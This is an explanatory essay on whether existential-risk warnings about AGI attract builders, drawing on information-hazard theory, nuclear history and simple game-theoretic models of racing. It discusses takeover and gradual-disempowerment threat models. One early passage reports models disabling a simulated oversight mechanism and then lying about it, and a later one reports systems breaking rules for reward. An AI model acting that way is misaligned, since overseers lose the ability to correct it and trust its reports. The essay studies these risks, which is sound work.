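# How existential-risk warnings signal that AGI is worth racing for

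## What AGI warnings claim, and why some fear they attract builders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build AGI. Researchers have warned for about two decades that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity, and the heads of those companies have more recently said the same. People who issue these public claims, known as existential-risk warnings, usually want governments and companies to slow down, or at least take more care. Some of them also fear that warnings can have the opposite effect, because certain listeners will want to be the first to own a technology powerful enough to overpower humanity.

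### The vocabulary

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how capable a system must be to qualify. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require human-level performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult and scores it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare AGI with the most competent humans. All three definitions concern what the system can do, so a system could qualify whether or not it obeys its owner.

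Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans living alongside it to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research might help build better AI, which would do that research better still. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that many now expect AGI within a decade.

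An existential risk is a danger that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future. A machine that took power and could never be removed would end that control even if it let people live, whereas the survivors of a terrible ten-year war could rebuild and choose again.

Warnings about AI describe two main routes to disaster. In the first, loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues think this would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Researchers have produced this behaviour on a small scale. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In the second, misuse, people cause harm with an AI system that works as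 they intend. The usual example is a novice who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that a person or group intends. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had behaved as the researchers intended in training, but it hadn't learned to seek the coin. It also matters whose aims a system pursues, because one perfectly aligned with a general planning a conquest would benefit hardly anyone except the general.

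A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view that AGI would give such a lead to whichever state or company controlled it, for instance through overwhelming military power. They reject the conclusion that anyone should therefore race to build it, and think the first developer may be less likely to achieve dominance than it seems. In one scenario that Rendall and colleagues discuss, AI finds and destroys an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so the enemy can't retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

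A race means rivals speeding up AGI development, sacrificing some safety, because each wants to be first or fears being second. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the idea of racing when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

### Two warnings from 2023

The best-known public warnings date from the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). The signatories held that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear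 war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive.

Warnings like these combine several claims: that AI will be very capable, that this may happen soon, that people may not be able to control it, and that someone should act. A listener can accept some of these claims without accepting the others.

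The letter makes all of them explicit. On capability, the signatories wrote of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". On timing, they said AI systems were already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and they called for a pause to begin at once. On control, they complained that laboratories were building systems that "not even their creators" could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

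The extinction statement contains much less. It includes a call to action and implies that AI could become very capable, since a weak system could not wipe out a species. It gives no date and does not explain how extinction would happen, whether through systems that escape control or through people who misuse systems that work. The drafters kept it brief to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts who worried in private see how many others did too. But they left out the details that would give a would-be builder a reason to stop. Someone who thinks the danger is misuse by bad actors may well conclude that more responsible people should build AGI first.

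The Future of Life Institute returned to the question of control in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

### How a true warning can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), written long before these letters, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set false information aside because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious.

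Bostrom's typology first sorts information hazards by what passes from speaker to listener. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that a bomb works can encourage others to try building one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea that is already public.

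Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a danger can help someone who wants to do harm, even if the information is already public. There are countless methods to choose from, and he calls finding the most effective ones a "vast search task". Public worry narrows that search. If a country's experts keep debating how to defend against viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. The better the experts are at finding their country's real weak points, the more the adversary learns from them. Writers on biosecurity often cite al-Qaeda, whose leaders took up biological weapons after noticing how much their enemies worried about them.

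Bostrom points out that keeping quiet can also backfire, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considered dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *What are information hazards?* (2020), a guide to Bostrom's paper for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats an information hazard as only a risk of harm, so the same information may still do enough good to be worth spreading. Bostrom evidently thought this was true of warnings about AI, since he wrote that creating AGI would bring a serious and indeed existential risk in the same paper where he explained how such warnings can backfire.

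Neither of the 2023 documents contained data that would help anyone build AGI, and the idea of AGI was decades old, so the remaining hazard is the attention they drew to it. The argument about weapons applies to AGI with two differences. Bostrom's adversary wants to cause harm, whereas a company founder or defence minister who hears an AGI warning probably wants no harm and is looking for the technology that will bring the most money, power or security. The harm would come from their haste. The second difference favours issuing AGI warnings. A virus that kills the enemy does what the attacker hoped, but an AI system that escapes everyone's control ruins its builder along with everyone else. A warning about loss of control is therefore also a deterrent, and it can attract only those who discount that danger.

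### The worry itself

The warning that AGI could overpower humanity implies that AGI would be immensely powerful, since a system that could defeat every government and army together would be stronger than any of them. A listener may accept that AGI would be that powerful, doubt that it would escape control, and set out to build it.

Some people worry that existential-risk warnings lead some listeners to seek control of AGI. These listeners hope for the power or wealth that AGI would bring to the person, company or state directing it, if anyone could control it. A stronger claim is that the warnings have, on balance, sped up AGI development. Evidence that warnings motivate some listeners to seek control does not establish this stronger claim, because the same warnings may have made many other people more careful.

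Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave perhaps the clearest account of how warnings about AI can encourage a race to build it in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend has to accept the first point before caring about the second, and the first is also easier to understand. So the friend grasps the power, misses the danger, and tries to make sure that the right people or countries build AI before anyone else. Karnofsky thinks that adding the word "dangerous" does not help much, because it tends to imply "powerful and important". He was especially worried about national-security officials, whom he expected to react with "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta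 build it first".

Karnofsky reports that he saw something like this happen in several significant cases, but he names none of them. His testimony shows that a well-connected insider took the problem seriously, but not how common the reaction is. Still, he says he disagrees with the argument that raising awareness had done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI.

Some warnings deliberately emphasize the power that superintelligence would confer. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that this raw power is the fundamental danger, whether or not a system ever goes rogue, and that people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk. That may well be the sounder analysis, but it also comes very close to advertising superintelligence to listeners who want power.

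This worry is different from the complaint that the warnings are false. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes that complaint in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), a reply to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that many key innovations are still missing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* had argued earlier that physical limits and constraints make extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Many AI researchers think superintelligence is closer than Newport does, and their expected dates have been getting earlier. Yet Newport also thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to superintelligence care less about the damage they do on the way, and he blames that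 belief for reckless experiments at OpenAI. If he is right on both counts, the warnings could still draw people into a race even though they are false and therefore not information hazards in Bostrom's sense.

Another complaint is that the warnings are insincere, and that executives talk of extinction to raise money from investors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer it in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that they and others gave the same warning years before the companies existed, with no corporate incentive to do so. They told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, but Altman and Musk went on to co-found it. The episode is good evidence that honest warnings came first. It is weaker evidence that warnings attract builders, since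 a warning can fail to stop someone without encouraging them.

Critics also complain that extinction talk distracts from the harm AI is already doing, a prediction that researchers have since tested in experiments on the public. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a "rogue human" with AI's help is a more likely and earlier threat than a rogue AI. They added that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to use the technology to gather wealth and power. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, saw the two concerns as compatible, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to deal with the harm that people already suffer from AI.

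Lazar and colleagues come closest to the worry that warnings attract builders, because they also consider who ends up with the power. But their remedy, giving present harms more public attention, would leave that attraction unchanged. Greater honesty or better evidence that the danger is real would not reduce it either, because a listener who expects to control AGI learns the most about its value from a speaker who is truthful, well informed and plainly frightened.

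## From "it could disempower humanity" to "it could empower whoever controls it"

Getting from the danger to the prize takes several steps, and the listener supplies most of them. Written out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

1. The system would be able to overpower humanity.
2. Someone could direct that ability.
3. One controller (a person, company or state) could get the system before others do, or keep it from them.
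4. That controller would stay in command as the system became more capable.
5. The gain would exceed the cost and the risk.

A listener who accepts all five premises has a reason to build AGI first, but a person who issues an existential-risk warning asserts only premise 1. People who warn about loss of control deny that whoever controls the system would stay in control, and many doubt that anyone could direct it in the first place. People who warn about misuse accept that someone could direct it. But signing the 2023 extinction statement did not commit anyone to the view that one country could keep AGI to itself, or that trying to would be worth the risk.

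Advocates of racing supply the missing premises themselves. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would give a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. The assumption about control combines premises 2, 3 and 4, because a country would have to direct AGI, keep it from others and stay in command of it. Evidence that AGI would be powerful supports none of these three premises, though a listener impressed by that power may accept them all.

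### Four hard cases

A large enough asteroid could wipe out humanity, which is as great a danger as any that AI researchers describe. But a warning about one gives no government a reason to want the asteroid, because nobody can steer it. The size of a danger is therefore not enough to make governments want the thing that causes it. If a space agency learned to deflect asteroids precisely, it would also learn something about aiming them, and the same warning might then interest military leaders.

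Attackers can't control a contagious pathogen once they release it, and it may spread to their own country. A government with a secret vaccine might still want such a weapon, as might a group whose members don't mind dying. A company whose leaders believe they have solved alignment is in much the same position as the government with the vaccine, because they hear the same warnings as everyone else but think they are protected.

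The United States kept control of its atomic bombs, but its monopoly on them lasted only four years. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing to superintelligence, points out that spies helped to end it. The Soviet test of 1949 then made the competition fiercer. The physicist Edward Teller and the atomic energy commissioner Lewis Strauss responded by pushing for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The leak that brought the H bomb debate out of the cold* (2021). A few months later, in a discussion printed by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), the physicist Frederick Seitz said that a large group of scientists feared the United States would fall behind militarily and lose its bargaining power. These scientists wanted the new bomb because the Soviet Union might get it, even though they did not expect a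 permanent monopoly. A warning about AGI could start a race among people who think the same way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first developer of AGI might not dominate, because dominance may require a wide lead. If AI capability is pictured as a series of numbered levels, the leader might have to reach level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to expect that at some level a lead of one is enough. Rivals could keep the gap small by stealing the finished model or training their own on its outputs. *Against racing to AGI* puts the security of leading AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would keep out the best-resourced state spies. A government that thought it was about to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leader, since weak security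 lets rivals keep up and security that keeps spies out gives rivals a reason to attack before the project is finished.

The last case is a hired army stronger than its employer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that security forces can overthrow a government that antagonises them, or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Most governments still stay in command, so an army that could overpower its employer need not mutiny. But soldiers need wages and have families among the population they guard. AGI might have no such ties and, unlike soldiers, it might quickly become far cleverer than its commanders. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a system that starts out aligned with its designers' aims may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that aren't aligned.

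Some rulers may nevertheless see AI as an army that cannot mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems appeal to governments partly because, "if successfully controlled", they do not build up power bases of their own or defy authority out of personal conviction. Premises 2 and 4 assume that this condition is met.

### Szilard's cobalt bomb

Perhaps the closest historical parallel to an extinction warning about AI is a radio programme about the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950, a few weeks after President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) explained the weapon on the American network NBC. One of the four speakers was Leo Szilard, a physicist who in 1939 had helped persuade the US government to take up atomic energy.

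Szilard pointed out that a builder could add to a hydrogen bomb an element that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. In a note to the printed text, he gave cobalt as an example. The explosion would throw this material into the air, and over several years it would settle as dust across the whole earth. He calculated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everyone. He acknowledged that the figure might be far higher, but thought that a country like the United States could accumulate even 10,000 tons in ten years without much difficulty.

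Whoever set off such a device would die with everyone else. Szilard asked who would want to kill everybody on earth, and answered that a country would only need to threaten to. In his example, the Soviet Union is losing a ten-year war and announces that it will detonate its bombs if the Americans advance any farther. He did not know whether either side would carry out such a threat, but he did not think anyone would risk ignoring it. His warning therefore also gave countries a reason to want the device, since its owner would be "invincible".

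Within a few minutes, Szilard and the chemist Harrison Brown moved from discussing a bomb that nobody could aim to one that a nation might use against an enemy, although neither wanted to promote such a weapon. Brown asked whether shorter-lived radioactivity might let a nation kill everyone in the United States without killing its own people. Szilard replied that this would take far fewer bombs than killing everyone on earth. He thought there would be a great temptation to let the westerly winds carry the dust to the enemy, although nobody yet knew enough about the weather to say whether that would work.

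Szilard also doubted premise 5. He thought the main expense of the hydrogen bomb would be protecting Americans from other countries' bombs, and he put the total at $40 billion a year, including $15 billion to move people out of the coastal cities. By his estimate, building the bomb would cost a country much less than protecting itself once others had built it too.

Three days after the broadcast, David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, accused the four speakers of spreading panic and of airing "ideas the Russians may not yet have thought of". Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many scientists also worried about panic. Hans Bethe, one of the four speakers, had himself opposed discussing the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, because the talk told the Russians that Americans considered it feasible. In a letter to the *New York Herald Tribune*,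 which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted, Szilard answered that if a house is really on fire, one should not keep it secret for fear of scaring the occupants. That is a good reply to the charge of spreading panic, but it doesn't settle whether the broadcast gave any government an idea, which is a question for military historians.

Military interest in radioactive weapons was about ten years old by the time of the broadcast. *A weapon too far* (King, 2022) traces British interest to 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls noted that wind could spread radiation from an atomic bomb over a large area. In May 1941 the American physicist Arthur Compton proposed that his country develop radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust* (Potter, Bidgood and colleagues) dates the first science-fiction story about radioactive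 dust, by Robert Heinlein, to the same year. Two weeks before the broadcast, Albert Einstein had already said publicly that a successful hydrogen bomb would make it technically possible to annihilate all life on earth by poisoning the atmosphere.

No rush followed, either. Britain gave up radiological weapons in 1955, and King says the reasons included technical difficulties, cost, public aversion and scientists' resistance. The United States and the Soviet Union also abandoned theirs, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Death Dust*. The cobalt bomb is harder to trace. King leaves it out because it is a nuclear explosive, and he reports that Britain's National Archives recently withdrew hundreds of files on atomic history, including later ones that covered the cobalt bomb. Some online sources claim, usually without a citation, that the US Air Force requested and studied such bombs. So there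 is no good evidence that Szilard's warning prompted military interest, though the closed files make it impossible to rule out.

King does document a different warning that encouraged military interest. In 1942 British officials asked the physicist Alan Nunn May to review an American report that Nazi Germany was planning radiological weapons. May then wrote one of Britain's first assessments of how such weapons might work, and partly because of it the British atomic bomb project studied them in detail the following year. May, who was also a Soviet spy, passed the warning about Germany to his handlers, who were not very impressed. The American report, unlike Szilard's broadcast, described a weapon that an enemy could direct. British officials liked the fact that radiation might take a week or two to kill, because civilians would have time to flee and an attacker could empty an industrial city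 without a massacre. They wanted a weapon whose effects they could limit, unlike Szilard's bomb.

Later writers have made Szilard's warning sound more like an achievement. The publisher of Smith's *Doomsday Men*, a history of superweapons, describes the broadcast as the moment when mankind realised it had "a truly God-like power" within its grasp. Writers on AI make the same comparison. Rendall and colleagues quote a remark that superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods, and use it to ask whether humans would remain in control. A reader more confident of staying in control could easily take the remark as a reason to build superintelligence.

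### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a disaster in which no AI system ever seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these institutions cannot run without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so businesses need human workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers who are willing to obey.

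AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people. A company that insists on close human oversight would lose business to one that lets AI make the decisions. People who lost their jobs would have less to spend, so producers would have less reason to make what those people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits could neglect its citizens without losing revenue, as states that live on oil revenue often do, and if it automated its security forces, there would be fewer humans who might refuse an order. Having the government redistribute the wealth would help with poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the worst case, people could not influence anything important or even afford necessities, even though every AI system had followed its instructions.

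This story offers no obvious prize to a listener who wants to control AI, because it ends with no person in control. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with the more familiar fear that AI will concentrate power in a few human hands. Politicians might still pass the laws, but they would rely on AI systems to recommend, draft and explain them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents instead of one.

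But there are smaller prizes along the way. The first company to drop human oversight gains customers, and the first government to automate its army and planning gains on its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist these pressures to lose out eventually to people who don't. An ambitious executive could read that as advice to adopt AI sooner than competitors, and would profit from doing so without owning a system that could overpower them. The warning might therefore speed up the use of AI and attract money to its development without persuading anyone that they could win outright.

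The owners of AI companies may also doubt that they would be among the losers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. This argument is weaker than their argument about workers, since owners would start with legal title, a great deal of money and the best AI advice. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped at AI that was cheap, capable and still easy to supervise, the owners could keep what the workers lost, and the outcome in the warning would be a prize for them.

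### How much control a builder needs

The best defence of the listener's inference is that AGI differs from hard cases such as an asteroid or a cobalt bomb, because the skills that would make it dangerous have many other uses. An AI that could overpower humanity would presumably do it by planning, inventing and persuading better than people can. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reports that advocates of racing expect the abilities that would bring military dominance to also speed up economic growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing. Evidence that AGI could overpower humanity is therefore also evidence that it would be enormously valuable, even to someone who doesn't want to dominate anybody.

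This kind of listener also needs only weaker versions of the other premises. A company needs its AI to obey only well enough that customers will pay, and only long enough to reward its investors. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when that earns a reward in training or testing, yet people keep buying AI.

This is a better argument for building AGI than for racing to build it. Katzke and Futerman observe that if the prize is prosperity, a state might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, whether or not it led its development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a finish line, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Being first matters most if it brings dominance. A listener who wants dominance has to believe that one controller could keep AGI from its rivals and stay in command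 of it, because partial control is no longer enough.

Katzke and Futerman argue against that listener. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But they reason that a system that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's survival.

The same assumption also implies a greater risk of losing control. To dominate, the system would have to outclass rivals' armies and whatever AI they had built by then, and Katzke and Futerman think this would probably require it to improve extremely fast. Methods of control that worked on earlier versions might then fail, and researchers would have very little time to devise new ones. A race would leave them even less time, and would tempt governments to move people from control research to making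 the system more powerful. So the more power people expect AGI to have, the less reason they have to be confident they could control it. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about world politics, where no authority stands above states. Superintelligence might let one state become that authority, but the AI might take that position instead.

Katzke and Futerman do not claim to know how likely loss of control is, and their argument does not show that control is impossible. Most armies, for example, could overthrow the governments they serve but never do. Someone confident that engineers can align superintelligence with its controller's aims could accept everything Katzke and Futerman write about its power and still want it. That confidence would have to come from evidence about control, which a warning about AGI's power does not provide. Someone who comes to believe that AGI would be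 more powerful than they had thought should expect both a larger potential gain and a larger potential loss. Whether racing then looks better or worse depends on the odds and the stakes.

Even a perfectly obedient AGI would obey particular people. People who argue that "we" must get AGI first usually mean a country, but Katzke and Futerman expect a single company, a project leader or part of the national-security establishment to control it. That small group would have the same advantage over its fellow citizens as the country had over its rivals, and could stage a coup far more easily than any group can now. The government that paid for the project would then have to worry about both the AI and the people running it. Legislators who voted for the project to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship might lose their say in how their own country is governed, even if it won the race.

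## When a warning makes racing more attractive, worked through with numbers

A warning can change several of a listener's beliefs at once: how much AGI would be worth, how bad a disaster would be, how likely a disaster is, and whether a rival is about to build AGI. Some of these changes favour racing and others discourage it, and a small model shows how they combine. The model's numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

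### An illustrative model

A listener, which could be a company or a state, has to choose between racing to AGI and holding back. Seven quantities matter:

- V is what the listener gains by controlling AGI.
- L is what the listener loses if a rival controls it.
- D is what the listener, like everyone else, loses if control fails.
- C is the cost of racing.
- p is the chance that control fails if the listener builds AGI.
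- r is the same chance if the rival builds it.
- q is the chance that the rival builds AGI if the listener holds back.

Suppose that a listener who races always gets there first. Racing then brings V with probability 1 − p, loses D with probability p, and costs C either way. A listener who holds back loses nothing unless the rival builds AGI. If the rival does, the listener loses L if the rival keeps control and D if it doesn't. Racing pays when its expected value is higher than that of holding back:

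(1 − p)V − pD − C + q[(1 − r)L + rD] > 0

If the two sides are equally competent, r equals p. Collecting the terms in p then gives the highest chance of failure at which racing still pays:

(V + qL − C) / (V + qL + (1 − q)D)

Let V and L both be 100 and C be 20. The table shows the highest acceptable p when a disaster is 10 times as bad as winning is good, and when it is 100 times as bad.

| Chance that the rival builds (q) | Highest p if D = 1,000 | Highest p if D = 10,000 |
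|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A listener who is sure the rival will hold back should race only if the chance of disaster is below 7%. One who thinks the rival is 90% likely to build should race even if that chance is as high as 59%. Making the disaster ten times worse deters both, but it has no effect on a listener who is certain the rival will build, because the term (1 − q)D is zero when q is 1. Disaster is then equally likely whatever the listener does, and racing affects only who owns AGI if control holds.

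Assuming that a racer always wins makes racing look better than it is. If a rival who builds still has an even chance of finishing first, the highest acceptable p falls from 20% to 13% at q = 0.5 and from 90% to 80% at q = 1, where D still cancels.

### What a warning changes

A hypothetical listener at first thinks of AGI as a modest product, with V, L and D at a hundredth of the values above, and gives the rival a 50% chance of building it. The listener then hears a series of warnings.

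| What the listener believes | V and L | D | p | r | Net gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is a modest product | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −19 |
| AGI is a hundred times more powerful | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +65 |
| Control is also more likely to fail | 100 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −65 |
| The rival is more reckless | 100 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +25 |

In the first row, the cost of racing is greater than anything at stake, so the listener stays out. The second row multiplies the prize and the disaster by the same amount and leaves the odds unchanged, but the listener now has reason to race. The gamble was already slightly favourable before counting the cost of racing, and the larger stakes raise its expected gain above that cost. Multiplying both stakes by about 24 would have been enough.

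This works only if the listener thinks control is fairly likely to hold. With q at 0.5, the gamble becomes unfavourable once p passes 23%, even if racing costs nothing. Above that point, greater power makes racing worse because it multiplies an expected loss. So a warning that AGI would be enormously powerful encourages racing among listeners who put the chance of failure below 23% and discourages it among those who put it higher. A warning about loss of control is meant to raise listeners' estimates of p above 23%, and the third row shows a case where it succeeds. Claims of progress on alignment can bring those estimates back below 23%.

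The last row changes only the listener's opinion of the rival. Company founders often believe that they would be safer than their competitors, and here that belief alone makes racing the better choice, even though the listener still expects a 30% chance of disaster from its own AGI. Opinions about the rival can also reverse the effect of D. Disaster contributes pD to the expected loss from racing and qrD to the expected loss from holding back, so a larger D favours racing whenever qr is greater than p. In the last row qr is 0.25 and p is 0.3, so a larger D still deters racing, but it would favour racing if r rose above 0.6.

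The listener may assume that a public warning also reaches the rival. In the third row, racing becomes worthwhile again if q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, as it might if the listener thinks the rival has just noticed how valuable AGI would be. But the warning might frighten the rival instead, and if q falls to 0.1, the gain of 65 in the second row becomes a loss of 11. The same warning could therefore start a race or prevent one, depending on how each side thinks the other interpreted it.

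### A rival who will build anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the case where a country's rival is certain to go ahead. Two countries compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost and takes nearly the whole prize if its AGI is aligned with its aims. If the AGI is misaligned, both countries suffer the same disaster. Waiting doesn't protect a country from that disaster, so its expected loss is the same whether it races or waits, and the loss cancels out of the decision. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

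Let π be the chance that the AGI is aligned, I the investment cost, and D the damage from a disaster if it is not. If the winner takes everything, leading beats following when the prize exceeds I/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". There, a country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if the other country deploys. With an investment of 20, a 10% chance of misalignment and disaster damage of 1,000, the thresholds are about 22 and 133. A prize of 100 falls between them, and the country that wins the race expects to lose 30.

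If the disaster is twice as bad, the upper threshold rises to 244 and the suicide region widens. In the basic model, the countries still deploy once the prize is worth 22, however bad the disaster would be, so a larger D doesn't encourage racing. It only means that more of those deployments are bad bets. A warning that persuades both countries that AGI is more powerful than they thought, and therefore both more valuable and more dangerous, would affect their decision only by raising the value. Persuading them that failure is more likely would deter them a little, because nobody profits from an AGI that escapes, but raising the chance of failure from 10% to 50% would only move the lower threshold from 22 to 40.

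A worse disaster does encourage racing if a country believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of keeping control. If a country gives itself a 90% chance and its rival 80%, the premium in the example above is 100. This exceeds the investment of 20, so the country would deploy AGI even if owning it were worth nothing. Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that humanity survives, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the incentives, and might speed it up.

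Tan's proposed changes are a bond that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, and a treaty that gives the loser part of the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the countries to wait as long as a planner acting for both would. The ideal bond would be twice the cost of global ruin, and Tan admits that nobody could post one that large.

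This reasoning assumes that waiting does nothing to stop the rival. Tan justifies the assumption by supposing that the race is already under way. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. In a standoff, the disaster doesn't cancel out of the comparison between striking first and waiting, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

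### A rival who might hold back

The conclusion is very different if each side would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so. This situation is called a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses almost the same model as the one above and finds that the race is a stag hunt if the chance of failure exceeds V/(V + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement to hold back is stable when the chance of failure is above 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the chance need only be above 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race makes no difference, because neither side expects the other to race.

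The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that holding back makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a rival could build AGI in secret and it would then be too late to respond. The two writers disagree about whether either side could trust the other, which explains their different answers on how dangerous AGI must be to justify holding back. Both answers appear in the first table, as 7% when the rival will certainly hold back and 59% when it probably won't.

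*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes a 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that if the American and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake. A listener convinced of D by a warning would then come to believe in V and L as well. This alone doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because multiplying V and D by the same number leaves V/(V + D) unchanged. Aschenbrenner's conclusion also requires a high q, which he expected because either side could easily break a treaty and would be strongly tempted to.

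A commenter on the post raised a different problem, that the prize may be larger than the author allowed. Superintelligence could let the person in charge live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If V and D are both 1,000, that person should race at any chance of failure up to 49%, even with no rival.

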